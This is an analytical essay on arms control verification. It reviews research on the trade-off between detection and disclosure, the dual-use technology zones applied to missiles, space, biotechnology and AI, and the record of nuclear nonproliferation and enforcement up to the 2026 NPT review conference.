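Coe and Vaynman test their theory in three settings: the great powers between the world wars, Iraq after 1990, and the Cold War. They calculate that the arms races in these settings account for about 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries.

In the 1920s and 1930s the great powers limited their largest warships but failed to limit armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build in an open yard, and Britain, France and the United States thought that spies and newspapers would notice one. Limits on aircraft were harder to check because a factory that made civilian planes could switch to bombers. Inspectors could have dealt with this, as Allied supervision of German disarmament after 1918 had shown. But the British Admiralty objected that inspectors would also discover how low Britain's stocks of war material had fallen.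 France might then stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. American officials worried that Japan would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

Coe and Vaynman mention in a footnote that the powers could instead have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, which would have made violations by their armies much easier to spot. Nobody wanted to give up cars and lorries for this. A government that proposed banning all genetic engineering or all AI to be sure of stopping the weapons would face the same objection.

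The Iraqi case draws on research by Gregory Koblentz. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In captured recordings, Iraqi officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

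Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off, Iraq would have admitted the inspectors everywhere and the 2003 war would not have happened. The recordings support the claim about inspectors, but the claim about the war is more doubtful because, by Coe and Vaynman's own account, the United States was also helping Saddam's opponents to overthrow him and might have continued after a clean inspection.

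The talks on intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s are the most encouraging of their cases, because negotiators changed the trade-off. The missiles travelled on mobile launchers that could evade satellites at night, so both sides needed inspectors. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time. It then realised that it could not accept such inspections itself, since they would have given the Soviets access to American work on stealth and radar. In the second round it asked for access to a single production plant, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the others. Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals were mainly protecting themselves from embarrassment. The 1987 treaty eliminated all land-based missiles of this class. In the terms of the worked bargain, the negotiators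 had reduced *c* and kept *q* high enough.

Three other things might ease the trade-off. A neutral inspectorate could report only whether a state was complying, though Iraq's experience shows why a state might not trust one. Better satellites and sensors reduce the need for inspectors. Open societies give away less when they admit inspectors, because outsiders already know so much about them.

### Two properties of a technology

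The same rivals often agree to limit one weapon but fail to limit another. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) attribute much of this difference to the technology itself. They point out that nearly every technology has both civilian and military uses, so dual use alone can't explain why some agreements succeed. They look instead at two properties that vary between technologies.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use of a technology. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by four attributes. The first is physical appearance. A warship has heavy guns and armour that a merchant ship lacks, whereas a pathogen is microscopic. The second is whether the military version needs its own equipment and production methods. The third is whether armed forces deploy the technology in a recognisable way, for example in underground silos. The fourth is how quickly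 civilian technology can be converted to military use, since a slow conversion gives others time to notice.

Integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. It has two attributes, the range of uses and the marginal cost, which matters because a technology that is cheap to produce and adapt tends to find more uses. Vaynman and Volpe score military and civilian integration separately. Armies use tanks widely, for instance, but civilian use of similar vehicles is limited to secure transport.

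Inspections reveal more when a technology is highly integrated. Other weapons may use the same technology or stand next to it at the same base. Even a visit to a civilian drone factory would show inspectors how many military drones the country could build in a war, and where to bomb to prevent it. Inspectors might also steal commercial designs. Vaynman and Volpe assume that governments worry most about military secrets, then about economic ones.

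Distinguishability therefore affects how much an inspector must see to have a given chance of detecting a violation, and integration affects how much else the inspector learns. Combining high and low values of each produces four zones. Vaynman and Volpe call the worst one the "dead zone", because states need intrusive inspection there but can't accept how much it would reveal. The table gives their expectations and a count of the results.

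| Zone | Military use easy to tell apart? | Widely used? | What states should be able to agree on | Episodes | Episodes with an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | Yes | No | Limits with various kinds of monitoring | 2 | 2 |
| Detection constraint | No | No | Intrusive inspection of a narrow range of activities | 6 | 3 |
| Disclosure constraint | Yes | Yes | Limits checked by intelligence services or restricted inspection | 16 | 16, three of them imposed on defeated states |
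| Dead zone | No | Yes | Almost nothing | 5 | 1 |

### What 29 episodes show

Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapons platforms in the modern era. Five changed so much that they divided each one's history into two periods, giving 29 episodes in total. To avoid missing anything, they checked their list against the texts of all arms control agreements from 1816 to 2010. For each episode, they wrote a case study, scored the two properties as high or low, and recorded what happened when states considered limits.

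Long-range rockets after 1970 and space technology before 1970 fall in the permissive zone. Most conventional weapons, including ships, aircraft, tanks and artillery, fall under the disclosure constraint. States limited some of these weapons without any inspections, and in other cases they allowed inspections but restricted them. For example, the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe limited when and where inspections could take place.

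States facing the detection constraint reached agreements on nuclear technology, chemical technology and early biotechnology, but failed to agree on early long-range rockets and made no agreements on early firearms or hypersonic vehicles. The dead zone includes cyber weapons, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, space technology after 1970 and drones after 2006. Drones entered it when cheap commercial models appeared and many military drones began to look just like them. The only agreement in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

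Vaynman and Volpe find strong support for their theory in 23 episodes, moderate support in one and neither support nor contradiction in five. No episode counts against it, partly because they judge the detection constraint generously. They predict that states under this constraint will find detection a severe but often solvable problem, so they can count both the success with nuclear technology and the failure with early rockets as strong support. They also count the Geneva Protocol of 1925 because it covered only the narrow and visible act of using the weapons, although it had none of the intrusive inspection they expect under this constraint.

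The gap between 16 agreements out of 16 and one out of five is still striking. But five is a small number, and the study records no attempt to limit motor vehicles, so the evidence for the dead zone comes from the failures to limit cyber weapons, drones and space weapons. The case studies are therefore more informative than the totals, especially where a technology moved from one zone to another.

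### Missiles before and after 1970

In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number of long-range missiles. At the time both superpowers launched satellites on essentially the same rockets they had built to carry warheads, often from the same sites. The Soviet Union had put Sputnik into orbit in 1957 on a modified missile. American intelligence had located the main Soviet space facilities by 1962, but reported that the civilian and military programmes shared rockets and launch pads.

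Knowing the rockets' locations was therefore not enough. The American plan would have required both countries to declare the factories that made space rockets, give notice of every launch and let observers examine each rocket beforehand. The Soviet Union refused. Vaynman and Volpe report in their appendix that American officials had also privately decided not to allow any inspections of such factories in the United States.

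By about 1970, space rockets and missiles had become distinct. Space rockets grew larger to lift heavier loads, and they still stood for days on well-known launch pads while crews filled them with liquid fuel. Missiles went into hardened silos, ready to fire at short notice, and later onto mobile launchers. A 1971 American intelligence estimate distinguished the two without difficulty. In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of the 1970s, the United States stopped demanding inspections and agreed with the Soviet Union on limits that each country could check with its own satellites.

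Vaynman co-wrote both studies, but they explain this success differently. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, which made it possible to check compliance from above. Vaynman and Volpe say the decisive change was in the rockets and would have mattered however good the satellites were. Both changes were probably necessary. Satellites had already found the launch sites in 1962 without solving the problem, but distinctive missile silos make compliance easier to check only if the other side can see them.

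Politics had also changed. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, and the Soviet Union had caught up in strategic weapons. Vaynman and Volpe argue that such factors can't explain why information problems ruined the earlier talks. Yet they write in their appendix that the Soviet Union also resisted limits in the 1960s because it was behind and expected to reach parity soon. Because several causes changed together, it is impossible to tell from the missile case how much any one of them mattered.

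### Anti-satellite weapons

Space technology moved in the opposite direction. In the 1960s satellites did a few specialised jobs, and American analysts could usually work out the purpose of a Soviet satellite from its orbit and radio signals. A 1966 report judged that the Soviet Union would find it extremely difficult to conceal bombs in orbit. The United States was therefore content to rely on its own intelligence, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons from orbit, has no provisions for verification.

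During the 1970s, spacecraft became able to manoeuvre and dock with one another. This ability allows a craft to approach a satellite either to repair it or to wreck it. Meanwhile, satellites became essential to ordinary military operations, such as navigation and targeting, and later to civilian business.

The superpowers tried to negotiate limits on anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89, and failed each time. In the first round, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle among the banned weapons. The Americans regarded it as a civilian vehicle but struggled to find a way to prove it would never attack a satellite. The Americans in turn suspected that Soviet satellites concealed weapons. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify, because systems built for other missions had some ability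 to attack satellites. It said inspection might help but could disclose information that created "an unacceptable risk".

The anti-satellite talks had stalled before the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, so the collapse in superpower relations after the invasion, which is the usual alternative explanation, does not explain why they stalled. In June of that year, the same two governments signed the second SALT agreement on missiles. In 1987, during a third round of anti-satellite talks, they agreed to detailed inspections of intermediate-range missiles. The political relationship was much the same in both sets of talks, but the technology differed, so the comparison is better evidence for Vaynman and Volpe's argument than the missile talks alone.

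A government that wants to keep a weapon can blame verification for its refusal to limit it. The public 1984 report is therefore weaker evidence than the internal papers from the Carter years, in which American officials who were trying to write a verifiable ban said that it would be extremely difficult.

Vaynman and Volpe use this contrast to argue that equality between rivals is not always enough. China seems unwilling to discuss limits until it has caught up with the United States. If it catches up by building more long-range missiles, Vaynman and Volpe expect the technology to pose few problems for an agreement. If the race is in cyber or space weapons, the two countries might be equal and both want restraint, but still be unable to check it. A technology can also move between zones. For example, Iran's space programme looks more like a missile programme now that Iran has launched a satellite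 from a mobile launcher and tested solid-fuelled space rockets.

### Chemicals and biotechnology

Vaynman and Volpe's scheme works less well for chemical technology and biotechnology after 1953, both of which matter a great deal here. They give the two the same scores. In both, outsiders struggle to tell military use from civilian use, the weapons have a narrow role in armed forces, and the civilian industry is widespread. Yet they place chemicals under the detection constraint, where they expect agreements with inspection, and biotechnology in the dead zone.

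They justify this in the appendix by asking which concern weighed more in the actual negotiations when the military and civilian scores for integration differ. Chemical companies at first resisted intrusive inspection. But governments already inspected and regulated them at home, their technology was mature, and a visitor could learn little from it that would help a competitor. Governments persuaded them to accept a treaty with inspectors, and the companies helped design procedures to protect their secrets. Biotechnology companies had newer and more valuable discoveries to hide, and they strongly opposed inspection.

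This account of the two industries is plausible, but it weakens the test because Vaynman and Volpe classify each technology by studying the debate whose result they want to explain. The value of the trade secrets and the attitude of the industry separate the cases, but they score neither.

The dates also make it very unlikely that biotechnology companies kept inspections out of the biological convention. States agreed on it in 1972, before most of those companies existed and a year before the technique that made genetic engineering commercially interesting. The appendix gives better reasons for the omission. The Soviet Union would not accept inspectors on its territory, and American officials, who saw little military value in biological weapons, assumed the Soviets had little reason to cheat. Industry's objections are more consistent with the later failure to add inspections.

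The comparison with the chemical industry is somewhat hopeful for genetic engineering. The chemical industry is inspected even though it is at least as widespread as biotechnology, so a large civilian industry does not rule out inspection. What companies have to hide matters more than the industry's size, and governments can influence this by regulating the industry at home and letting companies cover sensitive equipment during inspections. They can do less to make a weapons programme easier to distinguish from vaccine work.

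### Extending the theory to AI

Vaynman and Volpe conclude that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges". They expect military AI to look like civilian AI, with any sign of its purpose hidden in the code, so inspectors would need access to each system's inner workings. They also expect armed forces and companies to use AI for so many things that no state would allow such access, because a rival who learned how one system worked might learn how to defeat others.

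However, none of the 29 episodes concerns AI, and the study's criteria would exclude most of it. Vaynman and Volpe include only technologies that can be weapons or weapon platforms. They exclude components, production methods, support functions such as communications, and "enabling" technologies such as electricity, which improve many weapons without being weapons themselves. They describe AI as an enabling technology in their conclusion.

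Vaynman and Volpe had a good reason for the exclusion. In a quick scoring of examples, they rate semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, which would put both in the dead zone. States have made no arms control agreements on either, so including them would have made the theory look stronger. But Vaynman and Volpe think states made no agreements mainly because they had little to gain from limiting such things. By the same reasoning, the absence of past limits on enabling technologies is weak evidence of what states would do if they came to fear one.

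The conclusion about AI is therefore an extrapolation. It relies on the argument about detection and disclosure, and on AI's resemblance to the cyber weapons and drones in the data. The argument is strong for software inside weapons, perhaps stronger than for anything in the data. Converting a civilian aircraft factory took months, but an army can change a drone's software overnight, so an inspector who has read the code can't be sure the drone is still running it a few days later.

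This argument is less convincing for AI as a whole. States might limit things that are easier to see than the software itself, such as the number of armed drones or the computing power used to build the most capable systems. The history of missiles is also a reason to be cautious about treating any verdict as permanent. In 1964 a negotiator could reasonably have thought that nobody would ever be able to tell missiles from space rockets, but within ten years the difference was plain in satellite photographs.

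### Limits on behaviour

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states regulate behaviour rather than capability. A limit on capability restricts what a state may develop or own, while a limit on behaviour, such as the Geneva Protocol's ban on use, restricts what it may do. A limit on behaviour can achieve the containment aim of no use, but it gives up on the aim of no possession.

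This approach is attractive because other states can observe an attack without entering anyone's laboratory, so checking compliance reveals few secrets. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* predicts that future negotiators will divide their work in a similar way. They would limit capabilities that threaten nuclear deterrents and that states can monitor well enough, and separately identify behaviour that everyone should avoid because it could accidentally escalate a crisis.

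The drawback, as Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge, is that states can respond to a violation only after the damage is done. They think this may be tolerable given the alternatives, but that depends on the weapon. If a state breaks a rule against attacking satellites, its rival loses a satellite and can retaliate or withdraw from the agreement. The prospect of that response may be enough to deter both from cheating. But because both sides keep their weapons, neither would have much warning of a breakout, a move from permitted activity to a usable weapon before others can respond.

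Behaviour can also be hard to observe. The victim of a cyber attack may see the damage without knowing who caused it, and the same could be true of an outbreak of disease. A rule that a person must approve every strike is even harder to check from outside, because a missile does the same damage whether an officer or a program chose the target.

If a ban covers only the use of an engineered pathogen that spreads from person to person, the first violation could start a pandemic that retaliation would not undo. The ban would still be worth having, since it gives governments a reason to condemn preparations they happen to discover. But it would protect people only if it deterred the first attack.

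## What was and was not contained in nuclear weapons

The use of nuclear weapons has so far been contained, but their possession has not. The containment of use does not rest on a general ban, since the nine states that own the weapons have never agreed to one and have all stayed out of the 2017 treaty that would impose it. Agreements have had more influence on the spread of the weapons and the size of arsenals, where the record is mixed.

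### Owners and warheads

In March 1963 President Kennedy said that 15, 20 or 25 nations might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France had them at the time. Only China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea have joined them since, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. South Africa built a few bombs and destroyed them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads left on their soil.

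Kennedy was describing a danger rather than making a forecast, so comparing his figures with the outcome doesn't measure what policy achieved. Better evidence is that dozens of states now have the money and skill to build a bomb and have not done so. CSIS adds that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the NPT and its inspections.

The world's arsenals have shrunk from their Cold War peak of more than 70,000 warheads to about 12,187 in January 2026, according to L'Orient Today's *monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons*. That total includes some 2,440 retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026) attributes the continuing fall solely to Russia and the United States dismantling old warheads. But the number available for use rose in 2025 for the ninth year in a row, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's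 *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). The estimates below come from a table by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), *Forces nucléaires mondiales* (2026).

| State | Usable warheads, January 2025 | Usable warheads, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,309 | 4,400 |
| United States | 3,700 | 3,700 |
| China | 600 | 620 |
| France | 290 | 290 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 |
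| India | 180 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 9,614 | 9,745 |

Russia accounts for 91 of the 131 additional warheads, but Kristensen and Korda attribute its increase partly to new information about what Russia already had, so one year's rise is weak evidence of a new arms race. China's growth is stronger evidence. Its arsenal is expanding faster than any other state's, although even 1,000 warheads in 2030 would be only about a quarter of the present Russian or American stockpile, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

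### Why the bomb has a choke point

Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235. When a neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus, it releases two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. In natural uranium, the uranium-238 absorbs too many neutrons for an explosive chain reaction. Weapon designers therefore want uranium that is about 90% uranium-235.

The two kinds of uranium react the same way chemically, so a plant has to separate them by weight, which differs by only about 1%. Most modern plants spin uranium gas in centrifuges. Each centrifuge enriches the gas very slightly and passes it to the next, so a plant needs thousands of them.

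Engineers measure the effort in units of separative work. For each kilogram of product the work is

V(*p*) + (*F* − 1)V(*w*) − *F*·V(*f*)

Here *p*, *w* and *f* are the shares of uranium-235 in the product, the waste and the uranium fed in, *F* = (*p* − *w*)/(*f* − *w*) is the number of kilograms fed in, and V(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln[*x*/(1 − *x*)]. If the waste still contains 0.3% uranium-235, the formula gives these results:

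| Enrichment | Typical purpose | Share of the work needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 3.67% | Limit for Iran under the 2015 nuclear deal | 59% |
| 5% | Fuel for power stations | 67% |
| 20% | Fuel for research reactors | 89% |
| 60% | Iran's most enriched stock | 97% |
| 90% | Weapons | 100% |

The shares are high because enrichment removes most of the unwanted atoms early. Of every 140 atoms of natural uranium, one is uranium-235. Enriching to 5% removes about 120 of the other 139, and going on to 90% removes only about 19 more. A country that enriches its own reactor fuel has done most of the enrichment work needed for a bomb.

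The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one weapon. Producing that much from natural uranium takes about 5,400 units of enrichment work, or a year's output from 5,400 simple centrifuges. Starting from uranium already enriched to 60%, the same plant would need about nine days in theory, and somewhat longer in practice because its operators would have to rearrange the centrifuges.

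The alternative is plutonium, which hardly exists in nature. It forms in a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. A state must then dissolve the intensely radioactive fuel behind thick shielding in a reprocessing plant and extract the plutonium chemically.

Knowledge has been a much weaker barrier. In the 1960s the weapons laboratory at Livermore in California asked a few young physicists with no access to secrets to design a bomb, and within about three years they had a credible one. Governments could still contain the weapon because a design is useless without fissile material. The pessimists' second premise, that a weapon needs knowledge more than rare materials, is therefore false for nuclear weapons.

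Uranium enrichment is a choke point in making nuclear weapons, but it has become harder to control. The first American enrichment plants were among the largest buildings in the world, whereas Iran built a centrifuge plant inside a mountain at Fordow. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

### Counting the material

International inspection began as bookkeeping. A state declares its nuclear material, and its plants keep accounts of what enters and leaves each area. Inspectors compare the accounts with what they weigh and sample, and calculate

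material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The gap between the recorded and measured amounts of nuclear material is never exactly zero, because measurements are imperfect and some material sticks to pipes. Inspectors check whether the gap is larger than measurement error can explain. This method has a serious weakness at large plants. If a reprocessing plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, and the IAEA counts 8 kilograms as enough for a bomb. The agency therefore also uses cameras and seals, which show whether anyone has moved material between visits. It tries to detect a diversion within about a month if the material could go straight into a bomb, and within a year for low-enriched uranium.

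These checks covered only what a state had declared. Iraq belonged to the NPT and admitted inspectors to its declared sites while it worked on a bomb elsewhere. The world learned how far it had got only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. CSIS reports that experts later thought Iraq might have been less than a year from its first test. The IAEA's board responded by affirming that inspectors must verify that a state's declaration is complete as well as correct.

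The Additional Protocol of 1997 gave inspectors better ways to detect undeclared nuclear work. A state that accepts it must also declare its uranium mines, production of centrifuge parts and research on the fuel cycle. Inspectors can visit undeclared sites at short notice and wipe surfaces for dust, since a single particle can reveal unreported enrichment. But the protocol is voluntary, and CSIS counts 133 countries that have concluded one. Syria had not, and CSIS notes that the IAEA largely missed a reactor there before Israel bombed it in 2007.

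### The plan that failed and the bargain that worked

The first proposal for nuclear control was far more ambitious than the NPT. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the United States representative, proposed to the United Nations an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mining onwards. American advisers had drafted the basis of the plan. They doubted that inspection alone could work, because inspectors at a national plant would have to judge its managers' intentions. If the authority alone could run such plants, any national plant would be a violation. Baruch added a provision that no great power could veto the punishment of a violator.

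The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were in place. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed prohibiting and destroying the bombs first, then discussing controls, and keeping the Security Council veto. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without them. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

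Either order would have left one side exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to stop its programme and open its territory while the United States still had the only bombs. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to disarm with only a closed state's promise not to build bombs of its own. Historians disagree about whether better terms could have won Stalin over. That seems unlikely, because he had already ordered a crash programme in August 1945.

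The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) required much less of powerful states. China's 1964 nuclear test surprised both superpowers and, according to CSIS, pushed them to create the treaty together. They were rivals, but neither wanted more countries to have the bomb, and each could restrain its own allies. The United States promised to defend West Germany and Japan, which reduced their need for nuclear weapons. When South Korea and Taiwan began secret weapons work in the 1970s, the United States threatened to withdraw support, and they backed down. States that renounced nuclear weapons could also expect help with civilian nuclear power.

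The states without nuclear weapons knew the terms were unequal. Argentine diplomats called the result "the disarmament of the disarmed", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50*. In return for other states forgoing nuclear weapons, the nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament. They could easily keep that promise without disarming, and resentment about this has continued ever since.

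New Paradigms Forum's *Evaluating the NPT* suggests that superpower pressure on allies may have restrained proliferation more than the treaty did. CSIS replies that the treaty has outlasted the Cold War. France, China, Argentina and Brazil all joined after the Cold War ended, and in 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely. The effects of the treaty and of superpower pressure are hard to separate, because the treaty gave the United States a rule to cite and inspection reports to act on when it pressured a government.

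### Does the treaty itself restrain anyone?

Very few NPT members have built a bomb, but this could be true even if the treaty did nothing, because of what political scientists call a selection problem. States that don't want the bomb lose little by signing, and those that do want it can stay out, as India, Pakistan and Israel did.

CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reviews 13 statistical studies of whether the treaty reduced proliferation. Six associated membership with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. In the most careful study, published in 2016, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, then paired similar country-years in which one country had joined and the other had not. After matching, they estimated that a non-member had a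 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14% for a member.

A hypothetical example shows what could still go wrong. Suppose the treaty has no effect, and that 18 of 100 states secretly want the bomb and each have a 10% chance of pursuing it every year, while the other 82 each have a 0.5% chance.

| | States that want the bomb | Other states | Average yearly chance of pursuit |
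|---|---|---|---|
| 80 members | 5 | 75 | 1.1% |
| 20 non-members | 13 | 7 | 6.7% |

These averages almost reproduce the published result. Fuhrmann and Lupu's matching is meant to prevent this by comparing states with similar motives, but it can only match on motives that show up in the data, and a government that wants the bomb has good reason to hide that.

The hidden difference would have to be large. In the example, two-thirds of the non-members want the bomb, but only one member in 16 does. A gap of that size seems unlikely to remain after matching countries on known rivalries, wealth and similar factors. CSIS reports that Fuhrmann and Lupu's own checks also found that hidden factors would have to be quite large to reverse the finding. CSIS still says the question may be impossible to settle statistically, because no country joined at random. The treaty probably restrains some states,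 but how much is uncertain, and a sixfold reduction is probably too high an estimate.

A state's aims can also change after it joins. CSIS describes a government with nuclear ambitions that is bound by a treaty its predecessor signed and would reveal its plans by expelling the inspectors. The treaty can restrain that government even if its predecessor signed only because it did not want the bomb.

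### Enforcement in four countries

According to NTI's *What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?*, an arms agreement may depend on whether others can detect a significant violation, how soon they detect it, and how they respond. The response is the weakest of these for the NPT. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* points out that neither the treaty nor the IAEA has enforcement power. The agency can refer a violator to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action.

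South Africa built six bombs outside the treaty and dismantled them around 1990. It then joined, and inspectors checked its production records against the material that remained. The country had been under sanctions for years, but mainly because of apartheid. The war in Angola was also ending, and the white government was preparing to hand over power. This case shows that inspectors can verify disarmament when a state wants to prove it, but it is poor evidence that sanctions cause disarmament.

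Libya is better evidence that pressure can work. Although it was an NPT member, it secretly bought centrifuge parts from Khan's network. It gave up the programme in December 2003, after years of sanctions, months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, and the recent interception of a ship carrying parts. Eight years later, NATO aircraft supported the uprising in which rebels killed Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi. North Korean officials have since cited his fate as a reason to keep their own weapons.

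Inspectors found evidence that North Korea was violating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but other countries failed to stop it from building nuclear weapons. In 1992 the inspectors found that its plutonium declaration did not match their samples. North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT, suspended its withdrawal, and agreed in 1994 to freeze its reactor in exchange for fuel and other help. That deal collapsed in 2002 after American officials accused it of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Attacking it would have risked a war in which its artillery could bombard Seoul, and China was unwilling to let the country collapse. SIPRI now estimates that North Korea has about 60 warheads and material for at least 30 more.

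Iran's secret enrichment work became public in 2002, and sanctions followed. Under a 2015 deal, Iran limited enrichment and the other parties lifted sanctions. The United States abandoned the deal in 2018, and Iran later exceeded its limits. By June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, containing about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. Los Angeles Times' *U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (2025) reports the IAEA director general's estimate that this stockpile could yield as many as ten bombs, which is consistent with that amount of uranium-235.

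Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites that month. Before the attacks, inspectors had visited Iranian facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Afterwards, Iran barred them from the damaged sites, and European governments got UN sanctions reimposed. A second war began in February 2026. In September, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council, and two months later the agency reported that inspectors had recently seen only the power plant at Bushehr. The agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

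The attacks set back production. Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* reports that the director general saw no sign that Iran had tried to repair the damaged plants. But the most dangerous item was the uranium, and if it survived, 97% of the enrichment work is already done. Outsiders knew where it was before the first attack but no longer do. The attacks also ended the inspections that would have revealed a new programme.

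Iran argues that it need not accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack it. It also accuses its enemies of using the inspectors' authority as a pretext for the two strikes, which both followed IAEA findings. The complaint is self-serving, but it resembles Iraq's in the 1990s, and other governments may also conclude that inspectors' reports can lead to attacks.

*Enforcement*, a chapter of Jeffrey Kaplow's *Signing Away the Bomb*, finds that governments are less likely to severely punish violators that belong to many of the nonproliferation regime's other agreements, because membership suggests that their intentions are acceptable. South Korea admitted in 2004 that its scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium without declaring it, but the IAEA's board did not refer the case to the Security Council.

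These four cases also make sanctions look weaker than they are. Leaders who expect sanctions to hurt may never start a programme, so the governments that do start one are mostly those that thought they could withstand sanctions. Nicholas Miller's book on American non-proliferation policy takes this into account, according to an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable. The threat probably worked best on allies that depended on the United States, such as South Korea and Taiwan, but it worked badly on North Korea, which had little left to lose.

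### The position in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals, expired in February 2026. It had allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. Russia declared 1,549 in September 2022, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons*, then suspended its participation in 2023 and stopped supplying data. No treaty has replaced New START, so neither country has to limit its arsenal or let the other inspect it. SIPRI expects both to deploy more warheads, partly by loading them onto existing missiles, which is much faster than building new missiles.

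The NPT's members met in New York that spring to review the treaty. On 22 May the conference president, Do Hung Viet, announced that they could not agree on a final document. The main obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. American delegates insisted on it, and Iran refused to accept it in a text that no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities, diplomats told the Arms Control Association (*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). Negotiators had already cut from the draft an expression of concern about North Korea and a direct call for a successor to New START, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

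It was the third failure in a row, after 2015 and 2022, and Viet called it disastrous. Goodman (2026) observes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that a single regional issue caused the deadlock each time, and concludes that such conferences should not focus on regional issues. This more reassuring reading has some support, because the members kept expressing general support for the treaty while they argued. A failed conference does not release anyone from the treaty. But the states without weapons have now gone 16 years without an agreed plan for the disarmament they were promised, and Iran has shown that a member can very quickly stop seeing the advantages of inspection.

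Nuclear testing is also in dispute. A 1996 treaty bans all nuclear explosions, but it has never entered into force. The United States and China have signed without ratifying, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. North Korea is the only state known to have tested a bomb this century. In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered American testing to resume on an equal basis with other countries, although his energy secretary said the planned tests would involve no nuclear explosion. American officials have also accused Russia and China of very small secret tests, which both deny. Monitoring stations around the world reliably detect ordinary-sized explosions but can miss tiny ones, so the accusations are hard to prove or refute. Geo News reports that the final draft in New York still mentioned the risk that all three countries might resume testing.

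### Deterrence, restraint and luck

An arms control sceptic can accept all the evidence on the spread of nuclear weapons and still argue that agreements had little to do with their non-use. Nuclear powers may have held back because they feared retaliation, or the world may have been lucky.

There is a good deal of evidence for luck:

- On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By one crew member's account the captain ordered the torpedo made ready, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, helped to calm him. Others have disputed how close he came to firing.
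- On 9 November 1979 a training programme on American warning computers made it look as if a massive Soviet attack had begun. Officers checked other sensors and found nothing.
- On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, and it later turned out that sunlight on clouds had misled the satellite.
- On 25 January 1995 Russian radar crews mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached them.

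None of these incidents proves that war was one decision away, since other people would have had to act on each mistake. But 81 years without nuclear use are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If the yearly chance of use had been 1%, the world would still have had a 44% chance of getting through the whole period, and at 2% it would have had about a 19% chance. The record makes a yearly risk of 4% or more unlikely, but it is consistent with both 1% and 0.01%.

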